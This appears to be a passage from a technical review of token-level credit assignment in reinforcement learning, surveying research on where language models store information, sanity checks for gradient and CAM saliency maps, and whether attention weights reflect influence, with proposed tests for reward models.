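Here $x_{p\to x'}$ is the image with new content in region $p$. If the rewards are local, $D_{ip}$ is large only where patch $i$ lies in region $p$. A crude replacement such as a gray square may affect the network in ways that a repaired hand would not. SGA-Flow-GRPO doesn't need patch tokens to be local, because it takes its gradient at the image itself. The limits of small changes still apply to it.

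A reward can pass this test and still be useless for assigning credit. For example, the reward at each patch might depend only on that patch but measure its sharpness. It would then be high for a crisp sixth finger and low for a blurred wall, even if the prompt asked for the blur.

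## Measurements of where language models store information

Because a typical language model attends only to earlier tokens, the vector at token $t$ is in effect a summary of the prefix:

$$h_t=f(x,y_1,\dots,y_t).$$

A reward read from the activations at token $t$ can come from any earlier token, but not from a later one. The model uses those activations, which summarize the text so far, to predict what comes next, so they can also contain a forecast of text it hasn't written yet.

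In the answer "The capital of Australia is Sydney.", a probe for errors could respond at "is" (where the model may already be about to name the wrong city), at "Sydney", or at the full stop.

### Sentiment collects at commas and full stops

Some of the clearest evidence that information moves to later tokens concerns sentiment, meaning whether a text is positive or negative. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found a direction in activation space that tracks sentiment. The simplest of their five methods for finding it subtracts the average activation vector at negative adjectives from the average at positive ones. A token's sentiment reading is how far its vector points in that direction.

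Even the reading at an emotional word depends on other words. In "You never fail", the reading at "fail" is negative in GPT-2's first layers and becomes positive later. In 27 examples with negation, 78% to 100% of the readings changed sign, depending on the method used to find the direction.

Tigges and colleagues then tested which tokens the model relies on. They gave Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, short stories in which one character loves parties and another hates them. Each story ends with one of the two being invited to a gala and feeling "very", and they measured how strongly the model prefers "excited" to "nervous" as the next word. They replaced the information that certain tokens pass to later ones with the information the same tokens pass on in a story with opposite preferences. They kept the attention weights fixed so that the model could not compensate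 by attending elsewhere.

| Tokens replaced | Change in the model's preference |
|---|---|
| Whole phrases, such as "John hates parties," | −75% |
| The words without the commas | −38% |
| The commas alone | −37% |

The commas mattered as much as the words that state the feeling. Punctuation mattered more over longer distances. In a version where the phrases ended in full stops, replacing the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of replacing the words. The ratio rose to 1.15 when Tigges and colleagues inserted 22 tokens of irrelevant text after each phrase.

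They also tested real film reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly. Removing the sentiment direction from every token reduced accuracy from 100% to 62%. Removing it from the commas alone reduced accuracy to 82%, so by this measure commas account for nearly half of the effect. Removing the direction everywhere also shrank the gap between the model's scores for "positive" and "negative" by 71%, while removing it only at commas shrank the gap by 18%, about a quarter of the effect.

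If a developer used this reading as a credit weight to encourage a warmer tone, much of the update would go to commas rather than warm words.

Models differ in how much information they store at punctuation. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* reports a test on models fine-tuned on short logic puzzles, in which the vector at the first full stop was replaced with one from another puzzle. In a DeepSeek model, a swap at layer 4 produced the other puzzle's answer about 60% of the time, compared with about 20% at other layers. In a Gemma model, the swaps had almost no effect. A developer would therefore have to test the specific model that supplies the reward.

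### Rebuilding the prefix from one token

Sentiment is a single property. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, measured how much of the whole preceding text they could recover from one token. They combined the token's vectors from all layers into a single vector $e_i$, then trained a copy of the language model to reproduce the prefix from it. The score is

$$C_i=-\log P(w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}\mid e_i),$$

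where $w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}$ are the preceding tokens. A low score means that the token's vectors contain a lot of information about them.

On random passages from Wikipedia, determiners (such as "the"), prepositions and punctuation gave the best reconstructions, while nouns and adjectives gave the worst. Determiners and punctuation did best in all the models tested from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, possibly because a noun's vector has to encode the noun itself, while the vector for "the" holds little information about the word and has more room for context.

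A probe may therefore respond to something other than the word itself most easily at words with the least meaning of their own. But a trained copy of a language model can extract information that a simple probe would miss, so a good reconstruction at "the" doesn't mean that a linear reward read at that token would depend on the whole prefix.

Razzhigaev and colleagues also deleted punctuation and common function words from test questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the accuracy of Llama-3-8B fell from 43.0% to 41.9% without punctuation and to 36.5% without function words. It fell to 40.3% when GPT-4o deleted only the words and punctuation it classified as unnecessary for the meaning. They take these drops as a sign that the deleted tokens store context. This is weaker evidence than the reconstructions, because the deletions also make the text unlike ordinary training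 data, which could lower accuracy on its own. On a test with long contexts, removing articles barely changed the same model's accuracy (38.8% before, 38.9% after).

### Text the model has yet to write

GPT-J-6B continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) asked whether the vector at "in" already contains "York" as well as "New". They moved such vectors to the last token of an unrelated prompt and checked whether the model then made the same predictions as in the original text. This worked best with a prompt of ten vectors trained for the task.

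With vectors from a middle layer, the prediction for the token after next matched the original more than 48% of the time. Guessing that token from only the one before it matched 20.1% of the time. This baseline matters because the model also saw the preceding token when it made its prediction, such as "New" before "York". A linear readout, which is closer to an ordinary probe, did not see that token and matched about 25% of the time.

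These numbers are probably higher than they would be on ordinary text, since Pal and colleagues used only positions where the model had predicted the next token correctly. Accuracy was 95% when the model gave its predicted token a probability above 90%, but 26% when the probability was below 30%.

If a model is confident that the capital of Australia is Sydney, its vector at "is" may already contain the name, and a probe could respond there. Using the probe's output as a credit weight would then discourage the word "is". If the output were used as a redistributed reward instead, it would come before "Sydney" and so wouldn't count toward that word's credit.

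The risk is greatest when the probe runs on the generator itself. A separate reward model given the same text makes its own prediction of the next word, which at "is" may be "Canberra".

Some hallucination detectors deliberately forecast whether an answer will be wrong. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) tests probes at both the last token of the prompt and the last token of the answer, because earlier studies disagree about which is more informative. A detector that works at the end of the prompt can warn a user that the answer may be wrong, but it can't identify which word is wrong.

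### Facts that stay with the thing they describe

Some information stays near the words it concerns. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) trained linear probes on BART and T5. In one dataset, Alchemy, each text describes a row of beakers with colored liquids and then gives instructions, such as to drain one of them. The probe's task was to predict a beaker's final contents from the vectors at the words that first described that beaker.

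Li and colleagues could read a beaker's contents from the model's activations at that beaker's own description for about 75% of the beakers. When they used the description of a different beaker, accuracy was barely better than the 32.4% they got by always guessing the most common outcome. The choice of object mattered much less in their other dataset, a text adventure called TextWorld. Reading an object's state at mentions of a randomly chosen other object reduced accuracy only from 91.3% to 88.9% for BART, and from 94.6% to 93.2% for T5.

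Li and colleagues also showed that the models use the information stored at the descriptions. They took a text in which someone empties the first beaker and replaced the vectors for the second beaker's description with vectors from a text in which someone empties the second beaker. BART's next instruction was then consistent with both beakers being empty 57.7% of the time, up from 20.4% before the replacement. For T5, the share rose from 37.9% to 75.4%.

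These results only partly apply to left-to-right models. The probe could find a beaker's final contents at its description, before the instruction to drain it, only because the encoders of BART and T5 let earlier tokens attend to later ones. A left-to-right model would have to store the new contents at the instruction or later.

Even in BART, a reward read from the activations at a beaker's description would concern the right beaker but would also depend on the instruction, so it would not be localized. If the instruction were wrong, the reward would fall on the description, even though the description was correct.

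### Where hallucination detectors respond

When a model invents a name several tokens long, the first token often largely determines the rest. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, tested whether signs of hallucination are strongest at the first token. They took answers written by four models, in which annotators had marked the unsupported passages, and recomputed the models' output probabilities.

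The most useful signal was entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. It separated the first token of an unsupported passage from ordinary tokens with an AUC of nearly 0.8, but the AUC for later tokens in the passage was only slightly above 0.5. The model's uncertainty seems to drop sharply once the passage has begun.

Entropy therefore stays close to the choice, but it measures uncertainty rather than error, and a model can be just as uncertain between two correct phrasings of a sentence. The first token was also much easier to detect in some responses than in others.

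Snel and Oh did not test hidden states. These may behave differently, because a false statement stays in the prefix after the model has written it. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) compares correct and hallucinated answers to the same prompt. The vectors for the two answers are identical until the first token that differs, then move further apart with each step. Part of this distance arises because the two texts have less and less in common. But a probe trained on whole answers could detect the difference more easily well after the error than at the error.

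According to *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026), many methods judge whether an answer is true from the activations at the last generated token, but Orgad and colleagues found in 2025 that probes work substantially better at the tokens that state the exact answer. In "The capital of Australia is Sydney. It lies inland.", the exact answer is "Sydney".

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes that give every token a probability $p_i$ of belonging to an invented name, date or citation. A language model with web search labeled these entities as supported or not. Labels for whole entities are imprecise, because in "born in 2002" only the last token, "02", may be wrong. The training loss therefore has a term for each entity $s$,

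$$\operatorname{BCE}\big(y_s,\max_{i\in s}p_i\big),$$

where BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard loss for yes-or-no predictions, and $y_s$ is 1 if the entity is invented. For an invented entity, one high score anywhere inside it is enough. For a real one, all the scores have to be low.

During training, Obeso and colleagues gradually shift all the weight from a loss on every token to this term. By the end, the loss no longer penalizes a high score on a token outside the labeled entities, such as the full stop after an invented name. Their main evaluation also excludes those tokens, because it takes the highest score within each entity. The linear probe's AUC of 0.87 on Llama-3.3-70B shows that it can distinguish invented entities from real ones, but not which token of the entity it responds to or whether it keeps responding afterward. A developer would need to know both to use the scores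 as token rewards.

Some errors have no exact location. Obeso and colleagues point out that many false statements wrongly connect real things. For example, Sydney and Australia both exist, but a statement can be wrong about the relation between them. In such cases, the researchers' labels sometimes cover a whole phrase.

Even detectors trained specifically to mark wrong tokens are often imprecise. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned entire networks for this task instead of adding a probe to a frozen one. On incorrect mathematics solutions, the detectors had token-level F1 scores of 60 to 69 out of 100. Increasing model size from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters raised the score by 1 to 5 points, depending on the benchmark. The reference labels combined labels from GPT-5 and o3. GPT-5 alone scored only 84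 to 88 against them, so part of the difficulty is deciding which tokens count as wrong.

High accuracy can hide poor localization. Preiß's master's thesis, *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025), reports up to 96% accuracy at labeling parts of a text as false or not, although the method failed to locate the false passages precisely. Preiß suspects this is because false passages are rare. A detector that never marks anything as false would be 96% accurate if 4% of tokens were false.

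### How the answer is going, and what the last step changed

An answer that goes wrong usually stays wrong, so a probe that estimates whether the answer so far is on track should read low at every token after the mistake. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) therefore scores the state of the whole prefix separately from the evidence that the latest step adds.

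Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for both kinds of information in hidden states. They define the value of a prefix as the probability that the model will reach a correct answer from there. The value alone doesn't measure the latest token's credit. In the example about Australia's capital, the value is 0.6 at "is" and 0 from "Sydney" onward. If a method used the value minus 0.5 as each token's credit, "Sydney" and every token after it would get −0.5. Only the change in value distinguishes "Sydney" from the tokens that follow, so the methods in the theory section learn from differences between prefix values.

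Xu and colleagues trained small networks to estimate the value from hidden states, and found that less than 1% of a hidden state's coordinates were enough. Across four models and two benchmarks, the estimates predicted success with an AUC of 0.59 to 0.73 before the model began its answer. At the end of the answer, the AUC was mostly above 0.8.

Much of the outcome is therefore already predictable from the question, which also affects how much the value changes at each word. If the model gave Sydney a probability of 0.95 and Canberra 0.05, the value at "is" would be 0.05, and "Sydney" would lower it by only 0.05. "Sydney" makes the answer wrong whatever its probability, but the drop is small here because the model was already very likely to write it.

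A second probe estimates the change directly. Xu and colleagues divided solutions to mathematics problems into paragraphs, estimated the value at each boundary by sampling several continuations, and trained the probe to predict

$$\delta_t=\gamma\,\hat V(s_t)-\hat V(s_{t-1})$$

from the hidden state at the end of paragraph $t$. Here $s_t$ is the text up to that boundary, $\hat V$ is its estimated value, and $\gamma$ is a discount. They call the coordinates that this probe relies on "dopamine neurons", after the brain cells that respond to unexpected rewards.

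In a test of the probe, three models generated four candidates for each paragraph and continued with the one the probe scored highest. Average accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for random selection and 67.3% for selection by the model's own estimate of whether a candidate was correct.

This is some of the best evidence that hidden states contain something like credit for the latest step. But Xu and colleagues trained the probe, and compared its predictions with the sampled changes, only on paragraphs that changed the value by more than 0.3. The comparison therefore doesn't test whether the probe gives almost no credit to the many paragraphs that change little, as a method for assigning credit must. The search did include such paragraphs, but it only required the probe to rank four candidates. The probe also scores whole paragraphs, so it can't show which token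 in a paragraph was decisive.

### What stays near its source

How far information moves seems to depend on how much text it describes. Information about one word or object can stay close to it, while the sentiment or truth of a clause is often easiest to read at the end of that clause. Whether the whole answer will succeed can be estimated almost anywhere, starting with the prompt.

| Property | Where a probe can read it | Effect of using the reading as a credit weight there |
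|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about a choice | First token of an invented passage | Credit reaches the choice, but also harmless choices between phrasings |
| State of an object | Mentions of that object, though sometimes also of others | Credit reaches the right object, but may miss the words that changed its state |
| Sentiment of a clause | Emotional words, then commas and full stops | Punctuation takes part of the credit |
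| Truth of a statement | Exact answer, last word or full stop, depending on the model | Credit may arrive after the wrong word |
| The next few words | Tokens before those words | Credit arrives before the choice |
| Chance of a correct answer | Every token, including the prompt | Everything after a mistake gets the blame |

Each kind of drift needs a different remedy. When a whole claim gets one score, as with one of RLFR's probes, it doesn't matter where in the claim the information is. Scoring tokens by the change in value keeps later tokens from being blamed for an earlier mistake. Neither remedy helps when the hidden state already predicts the mistake, because the value then falls before the model writes the wrong word.

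## Randomization and masking tests of saliency maps

P2T, GRAIL and SGA-Flow-GRPO all base their credit on gradients. Researchers used such gradients to draw saliency maps for image classifiers long before anyone used them as rewards, and they have tested the maps much more thoroughly than the rewards.

### How the maps work

Let $x$ be an image and $S(x)$ the network's score for one class. The tests below mostly concern five kinds of map:

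- **Gradient:** $\partial S/\partial x$, the effect on the score of a very small change in each pixel.
- **Gradient times input:** $x\odot\partial S/\partial x$, which multiplies each gradient by the pixel's own value.
- **Integrated gradients:** $(x-\bar x)\odot\int_0^1\frac{\partial S(\bar x+a(x-\bar x))}{\partial x}\,da$, which averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image $\bar x$, usually black, to the real one.
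- **Guided backpropagation:** a gradient with a modified backward pass. At every ReLU, a unit that outputs zero when its input is negative, the method also sets negative gradients to zero.
- **Grad-CAM:** $\operatorname{ReLU}\big(\sum_k\alpha_kA^k\big)$, where $A^k$ is the grid of activations that filter $k$ produces in the last convolutional layer, and $\alpha_k$ is the average gradient of the score over that grid.

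### Random weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests of whether a map depends on what the network learned.

The first test replaces the network's trained weights with random ones and redraws the saliency map. It starts at the output and works down, one block of layers at a time, until the whole network is random. For Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, this takes 17 stages. Another version of the test randomizes a single layer and leaves the others intact. If a map reflects the network's training, it should change a lot.

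In the second test, they shuffle the labels of the training images and train a new network until it has memorized more than 95% of them. On new images it does no better than guessing. They then compare its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed the first, because its map hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also failed it. With shuffled labels, the guided backpropagation map did change, but it still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the class.

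The result for gradient times input and integrated gradients depends on how one compares the maps. When Adebayo and colleagues randomized the model's weights, the outline of a bird remained recognizable, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. But the signs changed, so when they ranked the pixels by signed value, the correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers.

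This matters for rewards because P2T, GRAIL and SGA-Flow-GRPO all discard the sign. GRAIL's saliency is the length of a gradient-times-input vector, so it keeps only the magnitude and drops the sign, which changed most in these tests. The effect may be weaker in text, since images often have large black areas where the product is zero whatever the gradient is, and token embeddings have nothing comparable. But if some tokens have embeddings with much larger norms than others, they will tend to get higher weights whether or not the network is trained.

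### Why a convincing picture proves little

Adebayo and colleagues compared the saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no training or network. The two looked strikingly similar for some methods, especially guided backpropagation. Edges tend to fall on the object that a person expects the network to use, so a map of edges looks like a good explanation.

They show how this can happen in a network with a single 3-by-3 filter, followed by a ReLU and a sum over the image. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine units around it are active. In a uniform area, either all nine are active or none are, so the gradient is the same throughout the area. At an edge, only some are active, so the gradient changes. The edges therefore appear in the saliency map even if the filter is random.

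Multiplying the gradient by the input has a similar effect. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied an image by random numbers instead of the gradient, the product still looked like the image.

Yang and colleagues use example maps to argue that their normalization for SGA-Flow-GRPO preserves active regions and their boundaries better than the alternatives. An edge detector would also preserve boundaries, so these examples can't establish that the maps show which regions mattered to the reward model.

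### The same tests on object detectors

A saliency method can pass the weight test with one network and fail it with another. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, applied it to three networks that find and label objects in photos. They tested guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of an image. They scored the changes in the maps by eye on six criteria, such as whether the map from the random network looked like the output of an edge detector.

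| Detector | Guided backpropagation (score out of 7) | Integrated gradients (score out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

SmoothGrad made no difference to these scores. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the network matters more than the method. Their result for guided backpropagation on EfficientDet-D0 is explained by the network's lack of ReLUs. Guided backpropagation changes the gradient only at ReLUs, so here it is identical to the ordinary gradient, which had passed the original tests.

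The results for Faster R-CNN are harder to interpret. According to the paper's text, every method passes, but according to its captions, this detector fails. With random weights, the detector's guided backpropagation maps had a checkerboard pattern, which raised their measured similarity to the original maps even though the pattern shifted across the image. The sample was only 15 images, and scoring by eye brings back some of the problem that the tests were meant to avoid. Still, a developer can't assume that a method that passed on one reward model is safe for another.

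### A network with a blind spot

The randomization tests can show that a map depends on the network, but not that it marks the right place. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (*CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, 2024) tested location directly by building a network that provably ignores part of every image.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues started from VGG16, a standard convolutional network, and removed its last pooling step, so that the final convolutional layer has a 14 by 14 grid of positions that all feed into a dense layer. They permanently set the weights from the bottom nine rows to zero and trained the network on ImageNet. Units in the remaining rows still receive some information from lower in the image, because each depends on a wide area. By tracing these connections back, they found that the bottom 54 of 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, can't affect the output at all. The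 network still classified 66.5% of images correctly, compared with 71.5% for a version without the mask.

They then made two sets of 100 images, each image with one animal in the usable part and another of the same kind in the dead zone. One set joins pieces of real photos, and an image generator produced the other. Their measure is the length of the map's values in the dead zone divided by the length of the whole map,

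$$\mu=\frac{\lVert\Lambda_{\text{dead}}\rVert_2}{\lVert\Lambda\rVert_2},$$

where $\Lambda$ is the map, enlarged to the size of the image. A correct map scores 0. A map with the same value everywhere would score $\sqrt{54/224}$, or about 49%.

| Method | Joined photos (%) | Generated images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ScoreCAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| AblationCAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
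| XGradCAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| EigenCAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Most of the methods favored the usable part, but all except HiResCAM marked the dead zone to some extent. EigenCAM did worse than a map with no information. Grad-CAM marked the dead zone even though it had passed both of Adebayo and colleagues' tests, so passing them does not guarantee that a map marks the right place.

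The cause is that Grad-CAM gives each filter one coefficient for the whole image. Suppose a filter has an activation of 2 at the top of the image and 2 at the bottom, and the gradient is 1 at the top and 0 at the bottom. The average gradient is 0.5, so Grad-CAM marks both places with a value of 1. HiResCAM multiplies before it averages anything:

$$\operatorname{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k}\odot A^k\Big).$$

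It gives 2 at the top and 0 at the bottom, which is correct here. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that the problem exists before training. In a simple network with random weights, more than 20 filters and half of its activations masked, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the masked half isn't black.

HiResCAM has a different error. Its map is blank over the bottom 61% of the image, although only the bottom 24% cannot affect the output. The rows in between affect it through units positioned higher up, and HiResCAM assigns their influence to those units' positions. In this report's terms, it marks the reading position and misses part of the source.

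Input gradients would pass this test automatically, since a pixel with no path to the output has a gradient of exactly zero, but patch rewards might fail it. Suppose a reward model computes its score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the class token, and a developer applies the same weights to every patch token to find the bad regions. Because these weights are the same across the whole image, like Grad-CAM's coefficients, a patch could get a strongly negative number even if the class token never used that patch.

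### Gradients that mark an empty block

An input gradient can also measure sensitivity correctly and still highlight a part of the input that has no useful information. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) tests this with BlockMNIST, a dataset in which each image has a signal block, which contains what the network needs to classify the image, and a null block, which contains nothing that distinguishes the classes. The signal block can be at the top or the bottom.

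In two standard kinds of network, the gradients consistently marked both the signal block and the null block. In a variant called BlockMNIST-Top, where the signal block was always at the top, they marked only the signal block. The paper calls the first result feature leakage, meaning that the gradient for one image also marks places where *other* images have their useful information.

This can happen with a linear classifier. Its score is $w\cdot x$, so its gradient is $w$ for every image. If the digit can be in either block, the classifier needs weights on both, and the gradient marks both no matter where the digit is. The gradient is still correct about sensitivity, because drawing part of a digit in the null block would change the score.

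For a reward, though, this could put the credit in the wrong place. If hands often appear in the lower left of portraits, a reward model may be sensitive to changes there even when that area contains only wall. This might help explain why Yang and colleagues saw large gradients in regions unrelated to the prompt, although they didn't test it. In text, a gradient might mark where solutions usually go wrong instead of the mistake in this solution.

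### Removing the parts that a map marks

Researchers can also run masking tests on an ordinary network, without a built-in blind spot. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) describes two common versions. The deletion test removes regions from the image, starting with those the map scores highest, and tracks the probability of the original class, which should fall quickly if the map is good. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the regions back in the same order, so a good map should make the probability rise quickly. The area under each probability curve summarizes the result.

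A developer could run the deletion test on a reward model by replacing the tokens with the most credit first, then comparing the change in score with the change when tokens are replaced in random order. This would directly measure the tokens' influence on the reward model, although the result would depend on what replaces them, as it does with P2T.

Jeanneret and colleagues build a vision transformer, HiT, whose class score is a sum of contributions from individual patches, instead of testing maps after the fact. Patch tokens in HiT never attend to one another or to the class token. The class token collects information from the patches but skips the later processing step that would mix this information together, so each patch's contribution can go through the final classifier separately.

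A reward model built this way would avoid the worst problems of patch tokens that describe the whole image, but each patch's score would still depend partly on other patches. Attention weights sum to one across the image, so a hand that attracts more attention leaves less for the wall. The class token's earlier contents also affect how it attends in later layers. Repairing the hand could therefore change the wall's contribution, even though the wall's own vector would stay the same.

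### Objections to the randomization tests

Yona and Greenfeld argued that the results of the original tests depend on the images and the task. According to Padmanabhan and colleagues, they combined images so that several objects, or parts of objects, appeared together, then compared the maps from trained and random networks. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. Their argument is reasonable because if a photo shows one object on a plain background, a trained and a random network may both produce a map of that object because there is little else to mark.

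The choice of similarity measure can also decide the result. Gradient times input maps look stable when compared by absolute value but unstable when compared by signed value, and checkerboard patterns in Faster R-CNN's maps raised a similarity score without marking the same places. Noise has the opposite effect of lowering similarity. A method that filled its map with new random numbers every time would pass both tests perfectly, since its maps would never resemble each other. A noisy gradient map could pass partly for this reason.

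Another objection is that when an experimenter randomizes from the top down, the lower layers keep their trained weights until late in the process, so a map can stay similar because much of the network is still the same. This doesn't explain the results for guided backpropagation in the original experiments. Adebayo and colleagues found that its maps hardly changed when they randomized any single layer or the whole network.

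Even with these objections, failing the randomization test shows that the map doesn't distinguish a trained network from a random one, though only on the images tested, so it can't show what training added there. Passing is weaker evidence, because a map can pass and still be noisy or have the location errors that the blind-spot test exposed.

### How to randomize a reward model

The tests would be easy to adapt to rewards. A developer would take a few hundred answers, calculate each token's credit with the trained reward model, then replace that model's weights with random ones and calculate the credit again. The comparison should rank tokens within each answer, using the values that enter training after any logarithm, normalization or clipping.

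Two reward models trained on the same data from different random starting weights would show how much agreement to expect from models that learned the same task. If a trained model and one with random weights agree almost as well as these two, most of the credit comes from the text and the architecture. In SGA-Flow-GRPO, two unrelated maps would agree on about half of the locations by chance, because the method subtracts the median and so gives half of the locations in each image a weight above 0.5.

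For the label test, the developer would randomly reassign which answer in each pair is labeled as preferred, train a reward model until it had memorized the random labels, and compare the credit it assigns with the credit assigned by the model trained on the original labels.

Text also needs a counterpart to the edge detector, such as a formula that predicts a token's credit from its position and identity, without running a network. GRAIL's weights, for example, peak at both ends of the reasoning. Pala and colleagues connect this with a known tendency of language models to attend to the beginning and end of long texts, and with the rule that tokens attend only to earlier ones. The tendency comes from training, but the rule is part of the architecture, so a random network has only the rule. If the peaks remained after randomization, they would not be evidence of anything the model had learned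 about mathematics.

To meet Yona and Greenfeld's objection, the answers should contain several places where the credit could plausibly go. One answer might be "The capital of Australia is Sydney. The capital of Canada is Ottawa." and another "The capital of Australia is Canberra. The capital of Canada is Toronto." The largest penalty should move from the first sentence to the second with a trained reward model, but there is no reason to expect it to follow the error with a random one.

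None of the papers on P2T, GRAIL and SGA-Flow-GRPO reports a randomization test of this kind. The closest is an ablation in which Wu and colleagues ran P2T with three different process reward models and got average scores of 53.8%, 52.4% and 50.0%. The choice of reward model matters, but each model supplied both the step rewards and the division of each reward among the step's tokens, so the ablation can't separate their effects. A better test would keep the step rewards from the best model and take only the token shares from a randomized copy of it.

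SGA-Flow-GRPO is even better suited to such a test. Its main comparison uses PickScore and ImageReward only for gradients, so Yang and colleagues could randomize both models without changing the reward. If training with maps from the randomized models worked as well, the gain from the spatial map would have to come from something other than what the two models had learned about images.

### When a gradient misjudges a whole token

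A gradient describes a very small change, but replacing "Sydney" with another token is a large one. For P2T, let $d=e_i-e_\varnothing$ be the difference between a token's embedding and the null token's. The exact effect of the replacement is the sum of all the small changes along the line between them:

$$R(E)-R(E_{i\leftarrow\varnothing})=\int_0^1\nabla_{e_i}R\big(E_{i\leftarrow e_\varnothing+a\,d}\big)^{\top}d\;da.$$

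P2T uses only the gradient at the real token, where $a=1$, and assumes that it is the same at every other point on the line. Integrated gradients would average the gradient along the line, but Pala and colleagues point out that this takes several passes per answer, which they consider too much computation during training.

The error can be large in either direction. Suppose the score is a probability $\sigma(z)$, and a token raises $z$ from −6 to 6. The true effect is 0.995, because the score rises from almost 0 to almost 1. But the curve is nearly flat at 6, so the first-order estimate is only 0.03. If another token raises $z$ from −6 to 0, the true effect is 0.50, but the estimate is 1.5, which is more than the whole range of the score.

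Comparing tokens within one step removes part of this problem. If the only curve is at the output, it scales every token's estimate by the same factor, and that factor cancels when P2T turns the estimates into shares. GRAIL's normalization within each answer also cancels it. The effects of curves inside the network don't cancel, because they can be much larger for one token than for another.

Repeated information causes a different failure. Suppose an answer names Canberra twice, and the reward model gives 1 if at least one mention is there:

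$$R=1-(1-a)(1-b),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are 1 if the first and second mentions are present. The gradient with respect to $a$ is $1-b$, which is zero when the second mention is there, and the same holds the other way around. Neither mention gets any credit, although removing both would lower the score from 1 to 0. Exact replacement of one token at a time has the same problem. A method has to remove tokens in combination to find it, as SCAR does when it calculates Shapley values.

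Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared a gradient estimate of each token's influence with the effect of replacing the token. OAR-P replaces each token with padding and measures how much the model's distribution over final answers changes, while OAR-G estimates this change from gradients. To test both, they looked for tokens that flipped an answer from correct to incorrect when they substituted the model's second choice and let the model continue from there. In 500 solutions, both versions ranked these tokens higher than entropy did. OAR-P did best at every cutoff, so the gradient estimate was less accurate but still useful. Average accuracy after training with the two versions differed by at most half a point on each of three models.

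OAR-G's estimate differs from P2T's. It measures the distance between the answer distributions before and after adding noise to the embeddings. Without noise the distance is zero, which is its minimum, so its gradient is also zero. Adding noise makes the gradient nonzero, but the token ranking then depends partly on which random noise the method draws.

P2T's estimate could be checked much more directly by comparing it with exact replacement on a sample of a few hundred steps. Exact replacement is too slow for training, but practical for a sample of that size. Wu and colleagues suggest that the estimate may be less reliable when the null token is an artificial vector, such as all zeros, but they don't compare it with exact replacement for any null token.

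## Tests of attention weights as a guide to influence

Attention Based Credit divides a reward model's score according to last-layer attention, on the assumption that a heavily attended token mattered to the score. Researchers began testing this kind of assumption in 2019, on text classifiers. Their early experiments mostly used recurrent networks, which go through a text one token at a time and carry a running state forward. A single attention layer then combines the states $h_t$ into a weighted average,

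$$c=\sum_{t=1}^{L}\alpha_t h_t,$$

and the network makes its prediction from $c$. This is an easier case than a transformer, because there is only one set of weights and the tokens have no other route to the prediction.

### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

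To test the first point, Jain and Wallace ranked the tokens of each text by attention, by gradient, and by how much the prediction changed when they left the token out. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. With a recurrent network, the average agreement between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across the datasets. With a simpler network that processes each token separately before the attention layer, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. They suspect that agreement is lower with recurrent networks because each state can depend on every word in the text, while a heat map shows that state's weight on a single word.

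For the second test, they kept the states fixed and changed only the weights. In one negative film review, the network attended mostly to "waste" and predicted a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Shuffling the weights at random changed that probability by a median of 0.006. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the prediction by at most 0.01. For the same review, they found weights concentrated on "was" that gave the same prediction. Such weights existed for many texts in every dataset. The main exception was hospital notes of patients with diabetes. A few words in these notes settle the diagnosis, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

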